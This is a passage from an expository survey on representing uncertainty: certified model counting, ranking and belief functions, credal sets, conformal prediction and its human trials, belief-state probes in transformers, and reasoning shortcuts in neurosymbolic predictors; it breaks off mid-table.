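The researchers tested their method on 180 formulas from a 2022 model counting competition. The compiler they used, D4, finished 123 within its time limit, and they fully verified 111 of those results. For seven more, they could prove only that every world in the circuit met the constraints, which makes the count a lower limit. They could prove nothing about the last five. Verification typically took 12.5 times as long as compilation, and some proof files were larger than 150 GB. They had run D4 thousands of times, though, without finding an incorrect result.

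### Errors in the checkers

*count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, October 2026) extends this approach with a tool that turns a certificate into a Lean theorem stating exactly how many solutions a particular formula has. On the same 180 formulas, the tool produced 96 theorems, with certificates of up to 33.9 GB. Of the other 84 formulas, D4 could not finish 57 within the time limit, certificate generation failed for 26, and one certificate took too long to check. Giving the generator more time produced eight more theorems.

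Nobody can read a 33.9 GB certificate, so a program has to check it. People can then trust this fairly small program instead of a complicated compiler, but it can also have bugs. Fichte and Szeider compared their results with two checkers from Bryant and colleagues' project. The faster one, which nobody had proved correct, reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. In the case with the smallest count, it gave 8,281,581,627,129,036,755 instead of 8,281,581,627,129,350,099. The difference is about 4 parts in 100 trillion, so the result looked plausible.

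D4 had counted correctly in that case, and the error was in the checker's arithmetic. When the checker simplified fractions, it sometimes divided by a number that didn't divide evenly and threw away the remainder. Changing one line fixed the error.

The verified checker got all 91 counts right, but Fichte and Szeider found that its correctness proof relied on two unproved statements in a software library. They supplied proofs that don't use those statements, and the program didn't need to change. Both the verified checker and count-catcher still depend on Lean's own software being correct. Fichte and Szeider also tested count-catcher on more than twelve million certificates for small formulas, many with deliberate errors, and it accepted only those with the right count.

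### Certified probabilities

Count-catcher ignores weights, so it can't certify a probability unless all worlds are equally likely. Fichte and Szeider leave weighted counts to future work, but Bryant and colleagues' verified checker can already handle them. The proof that the circuit contains the right worlds doesn't involve weights, and Bryant and colleagues also proved in Lean that their program computes the weighted sum correctly. To certify M2's 0.0196 probability of being faulty, one would certify the circuit once, use it to compute two sums, 0.000394 for the surviving worlds in which M2 is faulty and 0.020095 for all surviving worlds, and divide the first by the second. If a fault rate changed, the proof about the circuit would still be valid and only this arithmetic would need to be redone.

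Exact sums can be unwieldy. One weighted count in Bryant and colleagues' tests had 260,909 decimal digits. Most programs use floating-point arithmetic instead, which keeps a fixed number of digits. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) reports that weighted counts are prone to become too large or too small for the standard format to represent. Even when the result is accurate, the calculation does not show how accurate it is.

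Suppose 100 gates in a large circuit each have a fault probability of 0.0001. The world in which all 100 fail has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which the standard number format rounds to zero. The program would then permanently rule out a world that is possible. The paper's solution combines several number formats to guarantee whatever precision the user asks for, though higher precision takes more time.

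When even compiling the circuit is too slow, a program can certify an estimate. An approximate counter adds random parity constraints, each of which roughly halves the number of worlds, until few enough are left to list, and then scales the count back up. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) describes a verified checker for this method, which takes certificates from an untrusted counter and returns either a count or an error. The checker relies on another program to check refutations, which prove that no remaining worlds are missing from the list. The count is only probably close to the true number, so the certificate doesn't establish an exact probability.

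### What no certificate can show

All these certificates start from a list of constraints, and some also start from weights, but none of them shows that the constraints or weights describe the world correctly. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), which uses certified proofs to train language models to reason, states that its guarantee requires formal statements that match the meaning of the original text, consistent premises, and working programs to read and check the proof. If the premises contradict each other, a checker could correctly accept a proof of any conclusion.

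In mathematics, one can sometimes prove that the constraints represent what they are meant to. Fichte and Szeider certified the number of Latin squares of order 8, which are 8-by-8 grids where every symbol appears once in each row and column. They checked 737 certificates totaling 7.9 terabytes and proved in Lean that the solutions of their formulas correspond exactly to the grids they wanted to count. They could prove this because a Latin square has a precise definition.

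A circuit on a workbench has no such definition. If the real fault is the damaged wire that the model leaves out, a checker will still accept a valid proof that A1 is faulty. Similarly, one engineer could certify that M2 is faulty with probability 0.0196, while another whose model includes power surges could certify 0.041. Both calculations would be correct. To decide between them, the engineers would have to find out how often power surges occur in the building and how the surges affect the components.

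## Representations between a set and a distribution

The two engineers got different figures for M2 because each had to assume a model of something neither had measured. A possibility set avoids this problem, but it can't record that some components fail more often than others. Several other representations keep part of the numerical information and leave the rest unspecified.

### Ranking functions

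A ranking function gives each possible world a whole number for how surprising it would be for that world to be the actual one. At least one world has rank 0. The rank of a statement, written κ, is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true.

*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1992) interprets the ranks in a ranking function as orders of magnitude. If ε is a very small probability, a statement whose probability is roughly εⁿ has rank n. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding ranks, and adding probabilities corresponds to taking the lowest rank.

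If every component of the circuit has fault rate ε, a world's rank is the number of faults in it. When evidence arrives, the system removes the worlds that contradict it and updates the others by subtraction:

new rank of w = old rank of w − κ(evidence)

After the readings F = 10 and G = 12, the lowest remaining rank is 1, so the rank of every surviving world drops by 1. {A1} and {M1} now have rank 0, and the statement "M2 is faulty" has rank 1. The system believes a statement if its denial has a rank above 0. It therefore believes that M2 works, but believes neither that A1 is faulty nor that A1 works.

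The subtraction also supplies what the 1985 theory of belief revision lacked, a rule for updating an ordering. In de Kleer and Williams's continuation of the example, the readings F = 10 and Y = 4 each have a surprise of 1, and the other three have none. The total surprise is 2, the number of faults in the true world, {A2, M2}.

Evidence can also be unreliable, as when an engineer reads a meter in poor light. Goldszmidt and Pearl give two ways to handle this. The first treats a report's strength as the final degree of disbelief in a statement's denial, all things considered, and the second treats it as the amount by which that report alone should shift the disbelief. If two engineers independently read the meter and each report has strength 1, the first method leaves the disbelief at 1 and the second raises it to 2.

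If a system takes its beliefs from a ranking function and believes each of several claims, it also believes that they are all true, which a probability threshold doesn't guarantee. The drawback, as Goldszmidt and Pearl acknowledge, is that many small probabilities never add up to a large one. In a circuit with 400 gates, "some gate is faulty" has rank 1 before any measurements, so the system believes that all 400 work. At a fault rate of 0.01 per gate, the probability that they all work is only about 0.02. Ranks also can't distinguish A1 from M1 if one is twice as likely to fail as the other, because both rates have the same order of magnitude.

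A designer can supply rules such as "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly" instead of writing down a rank for every world. The system then gives each world the lowest rank the rules allow. A red bird that flies violates no rule and gets rank 0, while one that doesn't fly gets rank 1, so the system concludes that red birds fly. Every penguin violates some rule. The least surprising penguin is a bird that doesn't fly, which violates only "birds fly" and gets rank 1. Flying penguins must rank higher, at 2, so the system concludes that penguins don't fly.

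Goldszmidt and Pearl showed that a program can compute the priorities of n rules using on the order of n² log n satisfiability tests, although researchers had expected this to take exponential time. The program can then find the rank of any statement by binary search. It sorts the rules by priority, tests whether the statement can be true without violating any rule in the top half, and repeats the test on a smaller part of the list. With 1,000 rules, this takes about ten tests.

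Each satisfiability test can still be hard, because the problem is NP-complete. But if every rule is a Horn rule, which draws at most one positive conclusion from a list of positive conditions, the whole computation takes polynomial time. A similar method based on maximum entropy is NP-hard even for Horn rules.

### Belief functions

A ranking function still has to rank every world. Belief functions, used in Dempster–Shafer theory, let a person give weight to a set of worlds without dividing that weight among its members. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Azzolini, Riguzzi and Swift, 2025) gives the example of an urn in which 30% of the balls are red, 10% are blue, and the other 60% are either blue or yellow. The weights, called masses, are 0.3 on {red}, 0.1 on {blue} and 0.6 on {blue, yellow}.

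Each statement then has two numbers, a belief and a plausibility. The belief is the total mass of the sets whose members all make the statement true. The plausibility is the total mass of the sets with at least one member that makes it true, and it equals 1 minus the belief in the statement's negation.

| The ball is | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| blue | 0.1 | 0.7 |
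| yellow | 0 | 0.6 |
| red or blue | 0.4 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| blue or yellow | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The gap between the two numbers shows how much of the uncertainty comes from missing information. Red has no gap because the share of red balls is known, but blue has a wide one.

A belief function reduces to a probability distribution when all its mass is on single worlds, and to a possibility set when all its mass is on one set. Sophia, who knew nothing about the Austrian wine, can put a mass of 1 on {red, white} and still give heads and tails 0.5 each for the fair coin.

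This flexibility can require many more numbers than a distribution does. With n yes/no variables there are 2ⁿ worlds and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of worlds, and every set except the empty one can have mass. The circuit's five components would allow about 4.3 billion masses, whereas a full distribution has 32 weights. A belief function is therefore practical only if few sets have mass, as in the urn, or if the problem splits into small independent parts.

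Azzolini and colleagues take the second approach. They extend probabilistic logic programs, which combine ordinary logical rules with independent facts that each have a probability. Their Capacity Logic Programs also allow facts drawn from belief functions. If a player wins with a blue ball and heads on a fair coin, and a blue ball has a belief of 0.1 and a plausibility of 0.7, then winning has a belief of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and a plausibility of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

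If a program uses two facts about the same urn, it can't treat them as independent. It replaces them with their intersection, so "blue" and "blue or yellow" become "blue", while "blue" and "red" are inconsistent. Azzolini and colleagues prove that the resulting worlds fit the mathematics behind existing systems such as ProbLog, so it should be possible to implement the programs there. The intended use is a drone that monitors roads. Its vision system may recognize one vehicle as a Chevy and another only as a passenger vehicle, and the program shouldn't have to split the second answer among makes of car.

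Belief functions are harder to interpret after an update. Suppose someone draws a ball and reports that it isn't blue. Under Dempster's rule, the standard method, the mass on {blue, yellow} moves to {yellow}, the mass on {blue} disappears, and the remaining masses are rescaled. Red gets 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 1/3 and yellow gets 2/3. Belief now equals plausibility for each color. But for all we know, the urn contains no yellow balls, in which case the ball must be red.

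The rule makes more sense if masses measure the strength of evidence. A witness who supports "blue or yellow" supports yellow once blue is ruled out. Azzolini and colleagues note that people have understood belief functions both as a way to handle incomplete evidence and as a generalization of probability. A reader has to know which interpretation applies before using the numbers.

### Sets of distributions

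The other way to treat the urn is to keep the set of all distributions compatible with what we know, called a credal set. The lower probability of a statement is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. In the urn, the share of blue balls can be anything from 0.1 to 0.7. If we learn that the drawn ball isn't blue, conditioning each distribution separately gives red probabilities from 1/3 to 1.

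Suppose the engineer knows only that the fault rates of A1 and M1 in the circuit each lie between 0.005 and 0.02, and that the other three components' rates are exactly 0.01. We calculate the probabilities after observing F = 10 and G = 12 for each combination of the lowest and highest rates for A1 and M1.

| Fault rate of A1 | Fault rate of M1 | A1 is faulty | M2 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.492 | 0.029 |
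| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.199 | 0.018 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.797 | 0.018 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.503 | 0.015 |

Values between these extremes can't give a higher or lower result, so the probability that A1 is faulty is between about 0.20 and 0.80, and the probability for M2 is between 0.015 and 0.029. These intervals are more useful to the engineer than the single figures 0.498 and 0.0196 because they show that she can't yet choose between A1 and M1, but that throughout the range, M2 is unlikely to be faulty.

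A credal set can be so wide that evidence does not narrow its probability intervals. Snow (1994), in *Ignorance and the Expressiveness of Single- and Set-Valued Probability Models of Belief*, considers someone who represents complete ignorance by the set of all distributions. For each alternative, the set includes distributions that give it a probability close to 1, and some of these will barely change in response to any evidence that does not rule an alternative out. The interval for each alternative therefore remains 0 to 1 however much of this evidence arrives.

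The obvious repair, giving each alternative a minimum probability, requires strong evidence when there are many alternatives. With 100 alternatives, the distributions in the set would not all agree that one of them is more likely than not until the evidence was at least 99 times as probable if that alternative is true as if it is false. Snow instead uses a separate set for each alternative, in which only that alternative has a minimum probability. The system accepts a comparison when all the distributions in at least one set agree on it. With a minimum of 0.05, evidence 19 times as probable under one alternative as under another is enough to rank the first above the second, however many others there are.

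### When learning widens the interval

New information can also make a credal set less precise, which is called dilation. Suppose Sophia tosses a fair coin but doesn't look at it. A friend looks at both the coin and the wine and says only whether they "match" (heads with red, tails with white). Before the friend speaks, Sophia's probability for heads is exactly 0.5, and her probability for red is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

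If the friend says that they match, heads is true exactly when the wine is red, so her probability for heads becomes the interval from 0 to 1. If the friend says that they don't match, heads is true exactly when the wine is white, and the interval is again 0 to 1. She knows in advance that either answer will replace her precise probability of 1/2 for heads with this interval.

The philosopher Roger White used a similar case to argue against imprecise probabilities. The friend's answer gives Sophia no reason to favor heads or tails, so it seems that she should stay at 0.5. Her new interval could also cost her money. Suppose she can pay $40 for a bet that pays $100 on heads, and she judges bets by their worst expected value. She would accept the bet before hearing the answer, since the expected gain is $10, but decline it after either answer, so she would do better to refuse the answer even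 though it is free.

Defenders reply that the answer does change her evidence, because it links a coin she understands to the color of an unfamiliar wine. To keep 0.5 for heads after hearing "match", she would have to give red a probability of 0.5, which is the assumption she wanted to avoid. She can also protect herself by planning to buy the bet whatever her friend says. This plan has an expected gain of $10 under every distribution in her set, but it solves the practical problem only if she sticks to it after hearing an answer that makes the bet look unattractive.

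Adam Elga raised a related objection with two bets. Suppose the engineer's probability that A1 is faulty ranges from 0.20 to 0.80. One bet wins $15 if A1 is faulty and loses $10 if it works, and the other does the reverse. Each has an expected loss of $5 under some distribution in her set, so she may decline both. But accepting both would earn her $5 for certain. Someone with a single probability would accept at least one of them.

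She can reply that she should consider the bets together, in which case she would take both. The right answer is less clear if she declines the first bet and the second offer then comes as a surprise. If having declined the first bet obliges her to accept the second, she has to treat the second differently from someone with the same evidence who was never offered the first.

A more basic complaint is that the engineer has replaced one invented number, 0.01, with two, 0.005 and 0.02. This is fair, but she can make the interval wide enough to be safe and check which conclusions hold throughout it. A fourfold range for the rates of A1 and M1 made little difference to M2.

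### The cost of intervals in a network

A credal network is a Bayesian network whose tables contain intervals or sets of distributions. In its usual form, it represents every Bayesian network whose numbers fall within those limits. A program could find the lower and upper probabilities by trying every combination of extreme values. For the power-surge network, which has 11 numbers, that would take 2¹¹ = 2,048 calculations. With 50 components, it would take 2¹⁰¹, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

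An ordinary tree-shaped Bayesian network is easy to query, and so is a tree-shaped credal network if every variable has just two values. The program can then pass a lower and an upper number from one variable to the next. But a set of distributions over three values is a region that can have many corners, so two numbers can't describe it. Denis Mauá and colleagues proved in 2014 that inference in credal trees is NP-hard even if one variable has three values and the rest have two. Credal trees are easy to query again under a weaker definition of independence, but the intervals may be wider.

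### Conformal prediction

All three of these representations need someone to supply ranks, masses or limits. Conformal prediction starts from a trained classifier and produces a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The classifier's own probabilities don't have to be accurate. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the basic procedure, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate:

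1. Collect n examples with known answers that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct answer. A high score means that the truth looked unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

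With 99 examples and an error rate of 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set for a new case contains every answer the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. Suppose it gives A1 a probability of 0.55 of being the faulty component, M1 0.30 and M2 0.10. The set is then {A1, M1}. If it gave A1 0.90, the set would be {A1}.

The guarantee requires only that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. With 99 old examples and one new case, there are 100 scores of correct answers. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90/100. In general, the probability is k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it.

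The conformal set looks like a possibility set, but it can leave out answers that the evidence doesn't contradict. Elimination removed the world in which only M2 is faulty because the readings contradict it, whereas the conformal set leaves out M2 because of its low score, and M2 may still be the answer. The intersection of two correct possibility sets always contains the truth, but if two conformal sets each contain the truth 90% of the time, their intersection is only guaranteed to contain it 80% of the time. A conformal set can also be empty when no answer scores well enough, even if the evidence contains no contradiction.

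The guarantee is also only an average over cases. If the sets contain the truth 97.5% of the time for the easy 80% of cases and only 60% of the time for the hard 20%, the overall rate is still 90%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) criticizes researchers who treat sets with a single answer as especially reliable. It explains that such answers are often more accurate in practice, but only because the classifier was confident, and that the method doesn't guarantee that they will be.

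High coverage doesn't make a set useful to an expert. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels that several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the correct class but often included unlikely classes too.

### Trials with people

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 450 participants to test whether conformal sets help people. The tasks were to recognize objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, to identify the emotion in online comments, and to classify names in sentences. Participants got no help, a classifier's three most likely answers, or a conformal set. The three-answer lists and the conformal sets contained the correct answer equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter on average (1.7 to 2.5 answers) and varied in length with the classifier's uncertainty.

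On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). On the emotion task, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. Sets with a single answer helped most. Conformal sets had no consistent effect on speed.

Participants also seemed to understand how much to trust the sets. They chose an answer from the conformal set 92% to 99% of the time, within about one percentage point of the stated coverage on each task. But on the emotion task, people using the sets did worse than if they had always accepted the classifier's top answer, which was right 67.2% of the time. The same was true of the task with names.

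Nobody in this trial saw the classifier's probabilities. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) came closer to comparing a set with a distribution. Its 600 participants chose among 1,000 labels for each image. They saw either no predictions, the top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set without probabilities. Some images were distorted, for example by blur or snow. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct labels.

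| Images | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted, hard, smaller sets | — | 55.6 | 64.5 | 74.2 |
| Distorted, easy | — | 89.6 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| Distorted, hard, about 30 answers per set | 23.6 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 45.1 |
| Distorted, hard, about 91 answers per set | 52.2 | 40.9 | 30.1 | 51.1 |

Sets helped most on hard images, although the estimates in the first row have overlapping margins of error. On easy distorted images, people did better with probabilities. Accuracy with a conformal set fell to 52.8% on undistorted hard images with larger sets. When people with a conformal set mislabeled an undistorted image, the set contained the correct label 60% of the time.

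The distorted images broke the exchangeability assumption, so the guarantee no longer applied to them. The conformal sets still usually contained the correct answer because they grew much longer, while the top ten answers often missed it. This probably explains much of the conformal sets' advantage in the third row. In the last row, people did just as well without any help. The displays differed in length and in whether they included probabilities, so we can't tell from Zhang and colleagues' results which difference mattered.

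An average improvement can hide unequal effects. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran a second trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, in which 600 people classified photographs, biographies and voice recordings of people from different groups. For sets to contain the truth equally often for every group, the method has to give longer sets to the groups that the classifier finds harder. Longer sets are less helpful, so this can put those groups at a disadvantage, although many researchers had assumed it made the sets fair.

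For each group, the trial measured how much the sets improved people's odds of a correct answer, then divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Ordinary conformal sets | Sets with equal coverage for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

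Equal coverage made the gap larger in all three tasks. For photographs of older people, the estimated odds of a correct answer were 9% lower than without help, though this figure wasn't statistically significant on its own. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues instead recommend making the average set size equal across groups.

*Beyond Procedure* (2026) follows up this trial by replacing the human participants with a language model, which makes comparing methods cheaper. The model reproduced the main pattern in the human results, but the researchers had calibrated it to do so. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model would predict people's behavior with a new method.

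A shorter list of options can also help people make a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about fighting wildfires. An AI system limited the actions they could choose from, and an algorithm adjusted how strict the limits were. Players with this support did about 30% better than players without it and more than 2% better than the AI system playing alone.

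## Beliefs held by neural networks and passed to logical solvers

Conformal prediction uses a trained classifier's scores without examining how the classifier produced them. A neural network stores what it has learned as a huge collection of numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. Some researchers look for a probability distribution inside the network. Others have the network pass its beliefs to a set of rules or a logical solver, which works out what follows from them.

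### A distribution inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, is trained only to predict the next token, such as a word or part of a word, in a sequence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a network also represents a probability distribution over the hidden situations that could have produced the sequence.

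To know what the right distribution was, they generated the training data themselves from hidden Markov processes. Such a process is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities for each combination. One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a coin toss that gives 0 or 1. The hidden state is the position in the pattern. An observer who knows the pattern but not where the sequence began can work out the position by conditioning:

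new weight of state j = sum over states i of (old weight of i × probability that i emits the token and moves to j), rescaled to add up to 1

| Tokens seen | "0" is next | "1" is next | "R" is next | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The possibility set for each row contains the states with positive weight. Three rows give the same prediction for the next token but represent different beliefs. After 0, 1 the observer knows the position exactly and can be certain that the token after next will be 0. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose that knowledge and predict worse one step later.

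Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the tokens alone. For every input sequence, they calculated the exact distribution b over the hidden states and recorded the network's activations a, the numbers it computes while reading the sequence. They then used linear regression to find the W and c that make Wa + c as close to b as possible. Researchers call this kind of fitted map a linear probe.

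The main test used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Its exact distributions form an intricate fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. The probe found the same fractal in the 64 activations of the network's final layer, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A flexible enough fit can find patterns that aren't there, so they ran several controls:

- They repeated the fit at different points in training, and the fractal emerged gradually.
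- They fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, with a similar error.
- They shuffled which distribution belonged to which sequence, and the probe then put every point in the middle of the triangle.

Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network stores more than its next prediction. The process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. An observer can have 36 different distributions over the process's hidden states, many of which predict the next token equally well. The researchers measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs. Distances between the exact distributions accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. No single layer fully represented the distributions, so the probe needed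 the activations of all layers together.

### What a probe shows

A good linear fit shows that someone who knows the process can read the distribution off the activations, but not that the network uses the distribution to make its predictions. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the network does Bayesian updating.

A probe also can't reliably recover a possibility set. A mean squared error of 0.0004 means a typical error of about 0.02, which is roughly the probability that M2 is faulty in our circuit. A state that the observations rule out could therefore look the same as one that is unlikely but possible.

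Finding out whether a network uses a belief requires changing the belief and observing the effect. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did this with transformers that predict two simulated agents that respond to each other. Their probes recovered the distribution for each agent almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then replaced the part of the activations that encodes the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence.

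If the network uses that belief, replacing it should move the prediction to what exact conditioning gives for the new combination. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap in accuracy between an edit with no effect and an unedited network. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. These results are much stronger evidence that the network uses the belief than a probe alone, although Ehrlich and colleagues report that the method didn't work for every process they tried.

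### Separate beliefs about separate parts

A network that tracks several things could store one joint distribution or a separate distribution for each. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state, into a single stream of 432 different tokens. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes. A joint belief about all five varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs together vary in 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, although the network had room for many more.

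Keeping a separate belief about each process loses no information as long as the processes remain independent after each token. The researchers broke that independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer who sees a token then doesn't know whether to update all five beliefs or none of them, so the beliefs become linked, as the faults in A1 and M1 did after the reading of F. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, even though this made their predictions worse. They used more dimensions later in training, except when only 20% of tokens were random, in which case they stayed close to ten throughout.

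So these networks start with one probability per component, the same summary that misled readers of the circuit. This summary is efficient when it is valid. In Ehrlich and colleagues' experiment with five agents passing messages around a ring, separate beliefs have 40 dimensions, while a joint distribution has 59,048. But when the researchers hid one agent's actions in a two-agent process, the exact belief could no longer be split into separate beliefs and grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. The networks trained on this partial data also used more dimensions, 27 on average compared with 16.

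Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how the network computes these beliefs. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, they interpret attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, as moving information in the space of distributions.

All these experiments used small networks and artificial data for which the researchers could calculate the right answer. Nobody has a list of hidden states for ordinary English text, so researchers can't fit the same kind of probe to a commercial language model. Shai and colleagues point out that the full distribution for natural language would have more dimensions than the network's activations, so a language model could hold it only in compressed form.

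### Passing probabilities to rules

Instead of searching for beliefs inside a network, a designer can decide in advance what they should be about. A neurosymbolic predictor is a neural network that feeds a fixed set of rules. The network looks at an input, such as a photograph, and outputs probabilities for a list of concepts. The rules then determine the answer for every combination of concepts, and the program adds up the probabilities of the combinations that give the same answer:

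P(answer y) = sum of P(concepts c) over every c for which the rules give y

This is a weighted model count, like the ones used for Bayesian networks.

A standard exercise is to add two handwritten digits. Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.9 probability of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 5, and the second image 0.8 of being a 5 and 0.2 of being a 3. Two combinations add up to 8, so

P(sum is 8) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

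Each training example contains the two images and their correct sum, but does not label the individual digits. Training adjusts the network to make the correct sum more probable, and the hope is that the network also learns to recognize the digits.

The network may have learned the wrong digits, even though the result looks easy to audit. The digits are readable, the rule is ordinary addition, and a person can check that 3 + 5 = 8.

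### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose the training data contains only two kinds of problem, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The network gets every sum right if it reads each image of a 2 as the digit a, each 3 as 5 − a and each 4 as 6 − a. Any a from 0 to 5 works, so six different readings give the right sums.

| Reads a 2 as | Reads a 3 as | Reads a 4 as | Answer to 2 + 3 | Answer to 2 + 4 | Answer to 3 + 4 |
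|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Researchers call the five wrong readings "reasoning shortcuts". They pass every test on problems like the training data but fail on 3 + 4. A certificate for the addition wouldn't reveal the error, because the addition is correct and only the readings are wrong.

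The six readings are a possibility set, and each kind of training problem removes the readings that contradict it. Adding one problem, 2 + 2 = 4, would leave only the correct reading. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) counts the remaining readings for general rules and training sets. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that answers alone can't in general identify the correct concepts. To measure how often training on answers produces the wrong concepts, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides arithmetic, logical and safety-related tasks that provably have shortcuts.

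The most reliable fix is to label some of the concepts by hand, which is expensive. Without those labels, a network can at best spread its probability over the readings that fit, which shows users that the digits are uncertain.

### Why independence rules out "either of these two"

Most neurosymbolic predictors can't spread their probability this way because they treat the concepts as independent given the input. That assumption makes the sum over combinations much faster to compute.

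Suppose a network is given an image of a 2 followed by an image of a 3, and should be undecided between two readings in the table, (2, 3) and (3, 2). It should give each a probability of 1/2, since both add up to 5. Each image is then equally likely to be a 2 or a 3. If the program treats the images as independent, it multiplies these probabilities and gives (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3) a probability of 1/4 each. The probability of the correct sum falls from 1 to 1/2.

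No other choice of numbers works. Let p be the probability that the first image is a 2 and q the probability that the second is a 2, with 3 as the only alternative. To be certain of the sum, the program must rule out (2, 2) and (3, 3), so

pq = 0 and (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0

Either p = 0 and q = 1, which makes (3, 2) certain, or p = 1 and q = 0, which makes (2, 3) certain. Training rewards correct sums, so it pushes the network toward certainty in one reading, but the data don't determine which one.

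In terms of sets, the same limit means that if the concepts are independent, the support contains every combination of the values that each concept can take separately. It can be all four pairs in {2, 3} × {2, 3}, but not just (2, 3) and (3, 2). In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) prove that, for yes/no concepts, a model with independent concepts can express uncertainty over a set of readings only if, for every input, those readings fix some of the concepts and leave the others completely free.

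They also ran an experiment with pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, in which the answer is whether the two digits differ. Swapping all the 0s and 1s never changes this answer. All 20 of their networks with independent concepts learned to give the right answers, but 11 read 0s as 1s and 1s as 0s.

### Remedies from 2025

Van Krieken and colleagues tried networks that don't assume the two digits are independent. One outputs a probability for each of the four pairs of digits. Another predicts the first digit and then the second given the first. They trained each with the usual method, which rewards only correct answers, and with one that rewards spreading probability evenly over all the pairs that fit the answer. For comparison, they added a task without a shortcut, in which the answer is "no" only if both digits are 1. The network can learn what a 1 looks like from those cases.

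The calibration error in the table is the average gap between how confident the network was about the digits and how often it was right. All four versions gave the right final answer more than 99% of the time on both tasks.

| Network and training method | No shortcut: digits correct | No shortcut: calibration error | Shortcut: digits correct | Shortcut: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent digits, usual | 99.9% | 0.2 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
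| All pairs, even spread | 75.7% | 0.8 | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| One digit after the other, usual | 99.9% | 0.1 | 45.0% | 55.0 |
| One digit after the other, even spread | 88.8% | 15.0 | 51.0% | 10.2 |

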